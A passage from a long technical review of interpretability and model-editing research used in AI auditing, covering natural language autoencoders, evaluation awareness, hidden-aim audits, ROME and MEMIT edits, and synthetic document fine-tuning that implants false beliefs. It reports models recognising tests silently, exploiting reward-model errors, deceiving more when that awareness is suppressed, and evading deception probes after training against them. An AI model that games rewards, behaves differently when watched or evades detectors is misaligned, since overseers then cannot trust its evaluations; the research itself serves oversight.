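This second test had only 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, so it can't rule out chance-level performance. It also covered only claims about the conversation, which anyone can check against the transcript. It doesn't show how well NLAs describe a model's own plans or beliefs, which is where auditors most need help.

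Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found many false claims about the input text in the explanations, and the rate stayed roughly flat during training. Most of these claims were at least related to the text's subject. For example, one explanation of a passage about Korean historical records included the name of a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims about general themes were more often true than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use as a check on individual claims.

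Training for longer may not solve the problem. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for 500 rounds and tested them along the way. Every test score improved during the first 100 rounds. After that, the explanations became worse at revealing when a text was written, or how the model might have solved a maths problem, even though reconstruction kept improving. The NLAs may have replaced details useful to an auditor with details more useful for reconstruction.

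Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of false claims by having a separate judge model reward true claims and penalise false ones for 50 further rounds. When they did this throughout training, the explanations became vague. The method can only correct claims that the judge can verify. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) assesses each claim in an explanation separately for whether it is true of the activation and grounded in it, which is a more suitable test than overall reconstruction.

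### Unspoken awareness of tests

Anthropic has used NLAs to look for evaluation awareness that a model does not express in words. For each transcript, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from Claude Opus 4.6's responses and generated an explanation at each. They counted the model as aware if a grader found a reference to being tested in any of the 50 explanations.

By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned in its responses that it was being tested. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports rates of 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and 16% on a test of destructive actions during coding. The rate was below 1% in ordinary conversations from users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data.

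The low rate in real use matters because a transcript counts as aware if the grader flags any one of its 50 explanations, so a small error rate can greatly inflate the count. If the grader wrongly flagged 0.6% of explanations at random, 26% of transcripts would count as aware. Two of the researchers agreed with the grader on 97% of 186 explanations, which is not precise enough to rule out such an error rate. But the same error rate would also have affected ordinary conversations, so errors could explain the gap only if the grader made more of them on text that looked like a test.

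Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also changed how likely the model was to recognise a test. When they made the prompts more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations, though some differences were within the noise. The measure rose when they added a steering vector, a direction associated with being tested, and fell when they subtracted it.

Šekrst and Geld accept that these experiments show some internal state tracking the difference between tests and real use. But they object that the state might represent how artificial a prompt looks, or the format of a benchmark, rather than a belief that someone is testing the model. Either would produce the same results. The measure can also miss awareness. On a blackmail test, it gave a lower rate of awareness than the model's own statements indicated, apparently because a random sample of 50 tokens often missed the short passage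 that mentioned the test.

Whether this state changes what the model does matters most for safety. In the Opus 4.6 audit, Anthropic subtracted the direction with increasing strength across nine alignment evaluations. The model showed almost no awareness on six of them to begin with. On the other three, both spoken and unspoken awareness fell steadily as the subtraction grew stronger. This shows that suppression affects measured awareness, but not how it affects behaviour.

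In Opus 4.8, the same kind of suppression moderately increased unprompted deception and cooperation with misuse. But subtracting a direction can disturb other parts of the computation, so the size of the increase does not directly measure how much awareness had improved the scores. Comparing the effect with that of subtracting a random direction of the same length would help separate the two causes.

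### Looking for a hidden aim

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic had trained to seek high reward-model scores. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the model with different sets of tools. It succeeded only if it discovered that the model had learned about the reward models' errors and was exploiting them, not if it merely listed the model's odd behaviors.

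According to Anthropic, an agent with an NLA but no access to the model's training data succeeded between 12% and 15% of the time. Without an NLA, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and found explanations that linked this to known errors in reward models. The researchers had trained the NLA on general text that didn't include the invented documents about those errors, but the NLA started as a copy of the faulty model, so its weights already contained that knowledge.

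NLAs revealed an aim that other methods nearly always missed, which supports the claim that they help find faults. The absolute success rate is still low, and parts of the setup favoured the NLA. The researchers attached it to a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model errors. NLAs attached two-thirds of the way through often mentioned individual habits but not the aim. Auditors of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give more credit to evidence from inside the model, because they thought the old rules undervalued it.

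When the agent could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, it often found them almost immediately, and the NLA provided no benefit. The NLA raised the agent's success rate when it could also search the later fine-tuning data, which is where it then mostly looked. NLAs did not significantly increase the number of habits the agent found.

Others have found NLAs useful for uncovering simpler secrets. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) studied models trained to conceal a particular word. The researchers subtracted the original model's activations from the altered model's and had an NLA describe the difference. This revealed the word for most of the models, but the method requires a copy of the original model.

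### Explaining a fault that someone has found

NLAs are more convincing when researchers use them to suggest a cause and then check that cause by other means. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the NLA explanations mentioned Russian well before the model replied in it, and before the prompt contained any plausible clue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

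In another case, Opus 4.6 used a code execution tool on an arithmetic problem, and the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. NLA explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and used its own answer instead of the tool's. An attribution graph supported this account. The explanations mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

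Researchers can also test an explanation by editing it. For a couplet about a carrot, an NLA explanation suggested that Opus 4.6 planned to end with "rabbit". The researchers changed the explanation to refer to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two resulting vectors to the model's activations. The model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and usually used "mouse" or "house", though the steering worked only about half the time and some verses were odd.

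They did something similar with a prompt that asked for an odd number while a system message indicated that even numbers earned a reward. When they replaced "rewarded" with "penalized" in the explanation, the resulting vector made the model more likely to give an odd number. They take this as evidence that the explanation captured a belief behind the choice. Šekrst and Geld reply that the vector may just carry the edit's content into the model, much as a new instruction would. The experiment shows that the state influences the answer, but not whether the state is a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output.

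*Would this change your answer?* tests whether tools for explaining more ordinary behaviour help predict how a change to a prompt will affect the response. None of three activation-based tools, including NLAs, improved on a predictor that saw only the transcript. Optimising the prompts and settings overnight didn't help either. When a change to the prompt did affect the behaviour, the NLA output explicitly named the cause for only 0.6% of the claims. It usually mentioned both the feature and the behaviour but left the predictor to guess whether one caused the other. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances, in which case explaining them better wouldn't help.

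### When looking inside beats asking

If a model explains itself honestly, an interpretability tool may seem useful even though asking the model would work just as well. *Pando* controls for this with 720 small models that each make yes-or-no decisions using a hidden decision tree. For example, a model might approve a request only if logging is off and the risk score is above 70. Each input has ten fields, and the tree uses one to four of them.

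A third of the models learned to explain the true rule, a third learned to give a false explanation based on unrelated fields, and a third were not trained to explain. An auditing agent saw ten of a model's decisions and at most one extra source of information, then predicted the other 90. The table gives its average accuracy, with 90% confidence intervals of about two points either way.

| Extra information | Model not trained to explain | Model explains truthfully | Model explains falsely |
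|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Asking the model to explain its decisions worked best when its explanations were truthful. Relevance patching, which scores how much each field contributed to a decision, worked best when the explanations were deceptive or the model had not learned to give them. It is related to the gradient method, which measures how much a small change to each field would shift the model between yes and no. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

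A further analysis, which controlled for each field's identity and value, helps explain the difference. Whether a field belonged to the hidden rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in relevance-patching scores, but at most about 2% of the variation in scores based on sparse autoencoders. The autoencoder scores mainly reflected other things, such as which fields were present, rather than which fields the decision depended on.

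Even the successful methods had only a modest advantage. With four fields in the rule, every method scored between about 57% and 61%. A simple program with no access to the model's internals searched for decision trees consistent with the ten decisions. It averaged 78.5% on the models that gave false explanations, almost matching relevance patching, although it had the advantage of being told that the rule was a decision tree.

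Pando may also understate what sparse autoencoders can do. It used ready-made autoencoders for the Gemma model family, and these may have lacked features for the newly planted rules. The models had only 2 billion parameters, and the agent could not choose its own questions. Still, the rules were short and the relevant fields had names, so a method that fails here could well struggle with a vaguer fault in a larger model. On AuditBench, too, white-box tools helped mainly with the models that were easiest to audit.

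### The case for better baselines

Interpretability researchers often compare their methods only with other interpretability methods. Orgad and colleagues call this "grading on a curve" and want researchers to compare against prompting and fine-tuning, which often steer models better. They also want researchers to test whether findings carry over to other models and whether an intervention leaves unrelated abilities intact. At a 2025 workshop on making interpretability useful, 21.8% of submissions drew criticism from at least one reviewer for offering too little that anyone could act on.

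Orgad and colleagues nevertheless think it is too early to give up on interpretability, because language models in their current form have existed for only about five years and researchers can't predict which basic findings will prove useful. Orgad and colleagues also argue that the field has already contributed to practical methods, including latent adversarial training and model editing.

Their reply is most convincing for methods that researchers have compared with a simpler alternative. Latent adversarial training is one such method, and it reduced some failures that remained after ordinary fine-tuning. This shows that changing activations during training can be useful, but it doesn't show that researchers can explain what those activations mean.

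### Training against the detector

A tool can also stop working if developers train a model to score well on it. Suppose they penalise the model whenever a deception probe gives a high score. The probe measures only one direction in the model's activations, so training can lower the score by making the model honest or by making it represent deception in a different direction. If the second requires a smaller change to the weights, training may favour it, and the score will then be low even though the model still deceives. Naseem notes that lie detectors have difficulty with models trained to evade them.

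Developers can reduce this risk by keeping some detectors out of training and using them only to assess the trained model. But if they discard every version that a detector flags and keep trying until one passes, they are still selecting for faults that the detector misses. A detector therefore provides the strongest evidence the first time they use it.

### Trust without extensive testing

An interpretability tool would have to cover a very large part of a model's computation to justify trusting the model without extensive testing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' NLAs leave 20% to 40% of the variance in activations unexplained, and each covers a single layer. The unexplained variance might be harmless noise or contain a small but important signal. A model may also be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a backdoor.

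The computation required also limits coverage. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every activation at one layer for a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million tokens. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the computation by averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens, which made it easier to detect fabricated information that extended over a long passage. But averaging made a secret word harder to find, because the word showed up mainly at the start of the model's answer. They also fed activations from 28 layers into an NLA at once, which helped reveal secrets that were clearer in the early layers.

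Auditors would still have to choose inputs even if their tools covered every layer and token. Probes, sparse autoencoders and NLAs all work on activations, which a model produces only when it processes an input. If a dangerous mechanism stays inactive until a trigger appears, these tools may not detect it on other inputs. Some faults do leave traces on a wider range of inputs. In the hidden-aim audit, the NLA's output sometimes mentioned reward-model errors after a general question about the model's goals. But auditors would need to know how often this happens before relying on it.

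Orgad and colleagues argue that nobody can fully establish alignment without interpretability, because black-box tests can't reveal a model's goals. They also call verifying the absence of dangerous mechanisms "largely unsolved", even for models with public weights. Interpretability may therefore be necessary for fully establishing alignment but not yet sufficient.

For now, interpretability is more useful for improving tests than for replacing them. Developers can suppress signs of evaluation awareness to check whether a model's good behaviour depends on recognising a test. A clean result from an NLA audit would add much less. If an audit detected 15% of hidden aims and raised no false alarms, finding nothing would lower a 10% risk of a hidden aim only to about 8.6%.

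## Editing facts in a model

Casper and colleagues hoped that interpretability would also help developers make targeted edits to a model. Most research on model editing has dealt with simple facts, such as the city where a landmark stands, because it is easy to check whether an edit changed the model's answer. A method that can't reliably change a fact like this is unlikely to correct a hidden aim, which affects far more of what a model does.

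### Three tests of an edit

Suppose that a developer wants a model to place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle. Researchers usually test such an edit in three ways:

- Reliability means that the model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit, such as "The Space Needle is in the city of".
- Generalisation means that it also gives the new answer when the question has a different wording.
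- Locality means that its other answers stay the same, so it still puts Seattle's other landmarks in Seattle.

If an edit makes a model answer "Paris" to every question, it is reliable and generalises perfectly, but it has no locality because it also changes the answers to unrelated questions. An edit can also be reliable and local but fail to generalise, as when the model has only memorised a single sentence.

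Locality is the hardest to test, because nobody can check all of a model's other answers. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) point out that questions about random facts rarely reveal damage, since an edit is most likely to affect similar subjects. Their CounterFact dataset has 21,919 records, each with a false statement to insert, reworded prompts, and prompts about neighbouring subjects whose answers should not change. The model gives the false statements a low probability before the edit, so an edit can't succeed just because the statement was already likely.

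### Finding where a model recalls a fact

Meng and colleagues used CounterFact to test Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). To choose where to edit, they developed causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. The clean run records every activation as the model predicts "Seattle".
2. The corrupted run adds random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which usually makes the model lose the answer.
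3. The restoration run keeps the noise but puts back one clean activation vector, at a chosen token and layer.

If restoring that one vector brings back "Seattle", the vector probably carries information that the model needs for the answer. In GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5% over 1,000 facts. Restoring one vector at the last token of the subject's name, at layer 15 of 48, raised it by 8.7 percentage points on average.

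Each layer contains an attention module, which copies information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each token separately. When Meng and colleagues restored MLP outputs alone at the last subject token, they recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs alone. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve stored facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of its name.

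### How ROME writes a new fact

ROME treats an MLP as a store of keys and values. The first part of the MLP turns the incoming activations into a vector k, the key, which represents the subject. A weight matrix W then turns the key into a value Wk, which represents information about that subject. ROME changes W so that the same key produces a different value.

ROME computes the key by placing the subject's name after 50 random snippets of text, running the model on each and averaging the results. It then uses gradient descent to find the new value v, a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when substituted for the MLP's output. A KL penalty discourages changes to how the model describes the subject in general, so that it still describes the Space Needle as a tower.

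The new matrix W′ has to turn k into v exactly and disturb the other stored facts as little as possible. If the columns of K are the stored keys and those of V are their values, the problem is:

minimise over W′: ‖W′K − V‖², subject to W′k = v

ROME assumes that pretraining left W as the best fit without the constraint, which means that WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. With the constraint, and a vector Λ of Lagrange multipliers to enforce it, the best fit satisfies W′KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second and writing C for KKᵀ gives:

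(W′ − W)C = Λkᵀ, so W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Multiplying both sides by k and setting W′k equal to v then gives Λ:

Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The numerator is the difference between the value the developer wants and the value the model has now. The update multiplies a column by a row, so it is a rank-one matrix, which gives the method its name. Nobody has a list of the keys that pretraining stored, so ROME estimates C from a sample of Wikipedia text.

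A two-dimensional case shows how an edit can spill over. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, so that every key starts out as its own value. The edit should turn the key (1, 0) into (0, 1). Then Λ = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), and the new matrix is:

W′ = [[1, 0], [0, 1]] + [[−1, 0], [1, 0]] = [[0, 0], [1, 1]]

This sends (1, 0) to (0, 1), as intended. It also unintentionally changes the output for the key (0.6, 0.8) from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.4). That key points partly in the same direction as (1, 0), so it receives 0.6 of the change. The key (0, 1) is at right angles to (1, 0), so its output doesn't change.

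The matrix C reduces this spillover for the keys that the model uses most. If the stored keys weighed ten times as heavily along (0.6, 0.8) as at right angles to it, the same formula would give (0.6, 0.8) only 0.09 of the change. However, the output for the rarely used key (0, 1) would change to about (0.64, 0.36). A real layer has thousands of dimensions, so its keys can overlap much less, but similar subjects tend to have similar keys.

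Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 CounterFact records, making each edit separately to GPT-2 XL. The first two columns below give the share of prompts on which the new answer became more probable than the true one. The locality column gives the share of neighbouring prompts on which the true answer was still more probable.

| Method | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
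| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning one layer, with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| MEND, in which a second network predicts the weight changes | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME was the only method that did well on all three tests, but the standard was fairly low. The new answer only had to be more probable than the old one, so the model's actual output might still have been something else. ROME edits also work in only one direction. Changing the model's output about the Space Needle doesn't change its answer when someone asks for Seattle's most famous landmark, which would need a second edit. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from edited models and found ROME's more consistent with the new fact than those from limited fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent.

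### Editing many facts at once

ROME inserts one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT, which inserts thousands together. MEMIT drops the requirement that every new key produce exactly the wanted value, and minimises the total squared error over old and new facts. With the new keys in K₁ and the gaps between their wanted and current values in R, the solution is:

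W′ = W + RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

C₀ plays the same role as C in ROME, but includes a multiplier that sets the weight of the old facts relative to the new ones. In the two-dimensional case, if C₀ is the identity, old and new facts have equal weight, and the output for the key (1, 0) moves only halfway, to (0.5, 0.5). A smaller multiplier would move that output closer to its target but change the outputs for other keys more.

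MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, because smaller changes to each layer tend to do less damage. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, it edits layers 3 to 8 in order. The first edit closes a sixth of the gap, the next closes a fifth of what remains, and so on until the last edit closes the rest.

After 10,000 edits with real facts, GPT-J gave the new answer to 96.7% of the edited prompts and 89.7% of paraphrases. Its accuracy on unrelated facts hardly changed, from 27.0% to 26.6%. After 10,000 consecutive ROME edits, its accuracy was 21.0% on the edited prompts, 19.6% on paraphrases and 0.9% on unrelated facts. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same facts reached 69.6% on the edited prompts and did far less damage than ROME.

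*AlphaEdit* (2024) protects old facts more strictly by adding a null-space constraint. The change Δ to the weights W must satisfy ΔK₀ = 0, where K₀ is a matrix of the keys to preserve. Each preserved key then produces exactly the same value as before, because (W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀.

To preserve (0.6, 0.8) in the two-dimensional case, the change must act only at right angles to it. An edit can still send (1, 0) to (0, 1) without moving (0.6, 0.8), but it also moves (0, 1), which is not a preserved key, to (0.75, 0.25). If the developer adds (0, 1) to the preserved keys, no direction is left free and the edit becomes impossible. In a real layer, the stored keys probably use nearly every direction a little, so a practical method has to treat the least used directions as free. How well the method protects other facts therefore depends on the sample of keys used to find those directions.

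### Why tracing does not show where to edit

ROME and MEMIT edit the layers that causal tracing identifies on average across facts. If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, edits should work best in the layers where tracing locates that particular fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They traced each fact, edited it with ROME at various layers, and measured how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability each edit achieved.

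Tracing often located a fact outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, for example in layers 16 to 20, yet editing layer 6 still worked. At layer 6, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13), and in most layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

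Meng and colleagues compared tracing effects and edit success averaged over many facts, and both averages peak in the early to middle layers. Hase and colleagues compared the two fact by fact and found no relationship. They also found none with other editing methods, another dataset or GPT-2 XL, or even when the aim was to erase a fact, where knowing its location ought to help most.

They found a clear positive relationship between tracing results and editing success only when they redesigned the editing task to resemble tracing, by adding noise to the subject and training the model to give the right answer anyway. Even then, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation in editing success, and always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

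Hase and colleagues suggest that the model builds up information over many layers, so a change in one layer can override what other layers contribute. Many layers could store a given fact, and some happen to. Tracing shows which activations carry the fact during a run, but someone editing the model needs to know which weight change would alter the answer.

So developers may know where a model stores something and still not know how to change it. This weakens the case for using interpretability to guide editing, but doesn't eliminate it. Tracing helped Meng and colleagues choose the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. Hase and colleagues tested only short factual prompts on models of up to 6 billion parameters, and they expect interpretability to help with editing sometimes.

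### Tests that overstate success

Editing methods now regularly score above 90% on reliability. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Mirage of Model Editing* that much of this success comes from how researchers run the tests. They built QAEdit, a benchmark of 19,249 questions from standard question-answering datasets. They edited models to correct their wrong answers, then tested each edited model in two ways.

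The usual test of an edit relies on teacher forcing, which supplies the correct earlier words of an answer while the model predicts each next word. If the new answer is "Horacio Coppola" and the model gets the first word wrong, the test supplies "Horacio" anyway and gives credit if the model then predicts "Coppola". The test also stops the model once its answer is as long as the correct one, so it doesn't check anything the model would have added.

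The gap between accuracy with and without teacher forcing grows with the length of the answer. If a model gets each of four tokens right 90% of the time when the earlier ones are correct, it scores 90% with teacher forcing. When it has to generate all four tokens itself, it gets the whole answer right only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

In the realistic test, the model wrote its own answer until it stopped naturally, and another model judged whether the answer was correct. The table gives the results for single edits to Llama-2-7b-chat.

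| Method | Usual test | Realistic test |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 61.1% |
| ROME | 95.5% | 58.5% |
| MEMIT | 92.9% | 55.2% |
| MEND | 94.2% | 33.3% |
| WISE, which adds a memory module | 99.8% | 21.6% |
| GRACE, which also adds a memory module | 98.3% | 1.2% |

The average on the realistic test is 38.5%, compared with about 96% in earlier work. The questions explain little of the difference, because scores also fell sharply on older benchmarks. WISE and GRACE did worst, mainly because their models gave the right answer and then added false information, which the usual test cuts off. Without those two methods the average is 52%, so the 38.5% figure somewhat understates what ROME and MEMIT can do. But ROME and MEMIT still failed on more than 40% of the questions, and ordinary fine-tuning did slightly better than either.

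### Edits that ignore the rest of the sentence

Benchmarks check that an edited model gives the new answer when it should, but rarely check that it withholds the new answer when that answer would be wrong. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether edited models do this in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* In one of their examples, an edit changes the native language of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited model then completes both "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" and "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English".

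Liu and colleagues tested nine recent methods that locate a fact and then edit it, as ROME does. The performance of all nine collapsed on negated prompts in all four datasets. They also did significantly worse when the model had to judge whether a statement of the new fact was true or false. This task requires the same knowledge, but the correct reply no longer contains the word "English".

Language models can handle negation poorly even without an edit, so a wrong answer to a single negated prompt would prove little. A further experiment gave stronger evidence. The researchers edited models with negated statements, such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English". When they then asked for her language, the models still tended to answer "English", because the edit had linked her name to that word despite the "not".

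The design of ROME suggests why this happens. ROME changes the value that the model retrieves at the last token of the subject's name. Language models process text from left to right, so this token comes before the model reaches "is" or "is not", and the inserted value is the same in both cases. Later layers could still account for the "not", but the edit doesn't train them to do so.

Liu and colleagues compare this kind of editing to an adversarial attack, which finds the smallest change that produces a chosen output, regardless of what the change means. They argue that precise editing inherently conflicts with full understanding of the new fact. Their experiments support this claim for methods that locate and edit a single association, but not for every way of changing a model's knowledge.

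### Damage from successive edits

Developers would want to keep correcting a model as they discover errors. Yang and colleagues simulated this by making 1,000 edits in a row and found that the average success rate on the realistic test fell to about 10%.

The two-dimensional case shows how edits can undo one another. After ROME has mapped (1, 0) to (0, 1), the key (0.6, 0.8) has the wrong value, (0, 1.4). A second edit can restore the correct value, but it also moves (1, 0) from (0, 1) to (0.36, 0.64), which partly reverses the first edit. ROME's C doesn't help here, because it comes from text sampled in advance and doesn't account for the keys that earlier edits changed.

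*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied long sequences of single CounterFact edits to GPT-J. With both ROME and MEMIT, each edit did a little more damage to neighbouring facts, until the model failed abruptly. ROME's edits always worked until the collapse, but a single bad edit could disable the model. MEMIT was more robust to such edits and declined gradually for much longer, but some of its edits failed from the start. MEMIT's good results with 10,000 facts came instead from inserting them all at once, which developers can't do with errors they haven't yet discovered.

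### How deeply a model believes an edit

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, set a higher standard than the three usual tests. They define belief depth as the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in pretraining, and they measure it by three criteria:

- Generality: the model uses the fact in tasks where it matters only indirectly. A model that has learned that cakes bake at 450°F, not 350°F, should write code for a smart oven accordingly, and allow for the heat when it estimates a bakery's maintenance budget.
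- Robustness: the model keeps to the fact when told to question it, when asked to find errors in a text that assumes it, and during a four-turn debate with another model that argues against it.
- Internal representation: linear probes that separate true from false statements classify the implanted fact as true.

Researchers implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. The facts fell into four classes according to how much they conflicted with the model's existing knowledge.

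| Class | Example of a false fact | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Reports of the event, but not basic knowledge |
| Subtle | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge, on closer inspection |
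| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

For each fact, the researchers wrote a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true. They compared three ways of implanting the fact. For prompting, a model wrote 20 persuasive system prompts, and they kept the one that worked best. For AlphaEdit, they split the description into single-sentence claims and edited each one into the model. For synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), they generated 40,000 varied documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that presupposed the fact. They fine-tuned the model on these documents together with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

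When given a fact in its prompt, the model applied it in its work and reasoned from it, but often gave it up when challenged. AlphaEdit did badly throughout, often implanting one aspect or consequence of a fact without producing a coherent belief. The test shows that AlphaEdit is unsuited to complex facts, but it doesn't measure how well the method makes the one-line changes it was built for.

SDF did well on all three criteria for most facts. Models trained this way used the fact in practical tasks, defended it in debate and even tried to persuade their opponent. Telling a model that it had been trained on something false and should reason from first principles reduced its belief only slightly. Slocum and colleagues also had Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, think for up to about 1,200 tokens before it answered, but the longer reasoning barely helped it find the error.

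Standard probes classified most SDF facts as true, but they also classified most prompted facts as true, even though the prompted model dropped its facts under pressure. Passing such a probe is therefore weak evidence of a stable belief. A stricter experiment implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and trained probes to tell false from true. These probes identified most of the false facts, but missed all those that SDF had implanted about events after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five about earlier events.

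A probe may be able to single out an implanted fact even if the model believes it. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the probe may have picked up traces of that style. But a capable model that knew about synthetic document finetuning might use the same traces to work out which of its beliefs someone had implanted.

### Why SDF works without locating anything

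Researchers can use SDF without knowing where a model stores a fact, because training on documents changes whichever weights help predict them. Hase and colleagues found no link between where a fact is stored and where editing it works best, but SDF doesn't depend on one.

The documents also contain much more information than a single edit. ROME only optimises for one word after one name, so any change that produces that word will do. Thousands of documents use the fact in explanations, arguments and instructions, and a model can predict these much better by learning the fact and its consequences than by learning a crude link between a name and a word. Slocum and colleagues found that SDF generalised better than fine-tuning on paraphrases of the same description, and that the variety of the documents was a key reason. The description also settles details that a one-line edit leaves open,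 such as whether a different law of gravity changes the length of the year, though whether anyone can fully specify a correct edit is a separate problem.

SDF is weakest where a false fact conflicts with a great deal of other knowledge. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Training had added a belief without removing the knowledge that contradicts it. If developers use false facts to cover up dangerous knowledge, a different question may therefore draw out the original knowledge.

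SDF is also less precise than an edit is meant to be. Unless the training data included ordinary web pages and each synthetic document began with a marker, the model tended to bring up the implanted fact in reply to unrelated questions. SDF also needs new documents and a new training run for each set of facts, whereas ROME calculates its change to the weights directly. Slocum and colleagues tested isolated facts, not values or large systems of connected beliefs, which are closer to what developers would have to change in a misaligned model.

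### Beliefs supplied in the prompt

*Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) presents a method meant to avoid a separate training run for every fact. The method, prompt-conditioned SDF, trains one model to believe whatever appears in a marked field of its system prompt. Each training document follows a prompt that states the document's false fact in that field. After training on many facts, the model should also believe a new fact placed there.

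The main tests used Qwen3-8B. The belief rate was the share of answers in which the model acted on the fact without mentioning, even in its reasoning, that the prompt had supplied it. On simple questions about facts absent from training, the rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. Each tenfold increase beyond 100 facts added about 0.1 on average. However, the test facts came from the same generator as the training facts, and the rates were lower on two public datasets.

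For most classes of fact, the model reasoned about indirect consequences nearly as well as models with ordinary SDF. But it was less likely to stand by a fact when a user said authoritative sources contradicted it. It also did worse on events after its knowledge cutoff, which it tended to attribute to the prompt because it had no knowledge of its own about them.

Prompt-conditioned SDF did have an advantage in locality. When Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real or fictional, they found that ordinary SDF had damaged the models' ability to tell the difference, while prompt-conditioned SDF preserved most of it.

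Further training with reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for acting on the fact without citing the prompt, raised the belief rate again. Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that this makes the measure harder to trust, because the model could earn the reward either by believing the fact or by learning not to mention its source. They also decoded activations from the middle layers into words and counted terms such as "false" and "wrong". In the trained models, these terms were about as rare for facts in the marked field as for true statements. This suggests that the models did not internally represent the facts as false, at least not in a form the decoder could detect.

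Developers could use such a model to deal with evaluation awareness by making it believe during a test that it is in real use. In early trials, telling the model this in the marked field did not clearly work better than in an ordinary system prompt, partly because these small models often already acted as if they believed the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger do not claim that their models believed statements in the field about their own situation. They tested models of 7 to 27 billion parameters and expect that more capable ones could be harder to convince, because they know more and may notice that a statement conflicts with what they know.

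## Steering and editing behaviour

A fact edit changes the answer to one question about one subject, but a behaviour such as sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users whether or not they are right, has no such definite target. Sycophancy can appear in medical advice, code reviews and feedback on poetry, so developers have to change it across many contexts. They also have to avoid replacing it with an equally crude habit, such as always disagreeing, because a model should still agree with users who are right.

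### Building a steering vector

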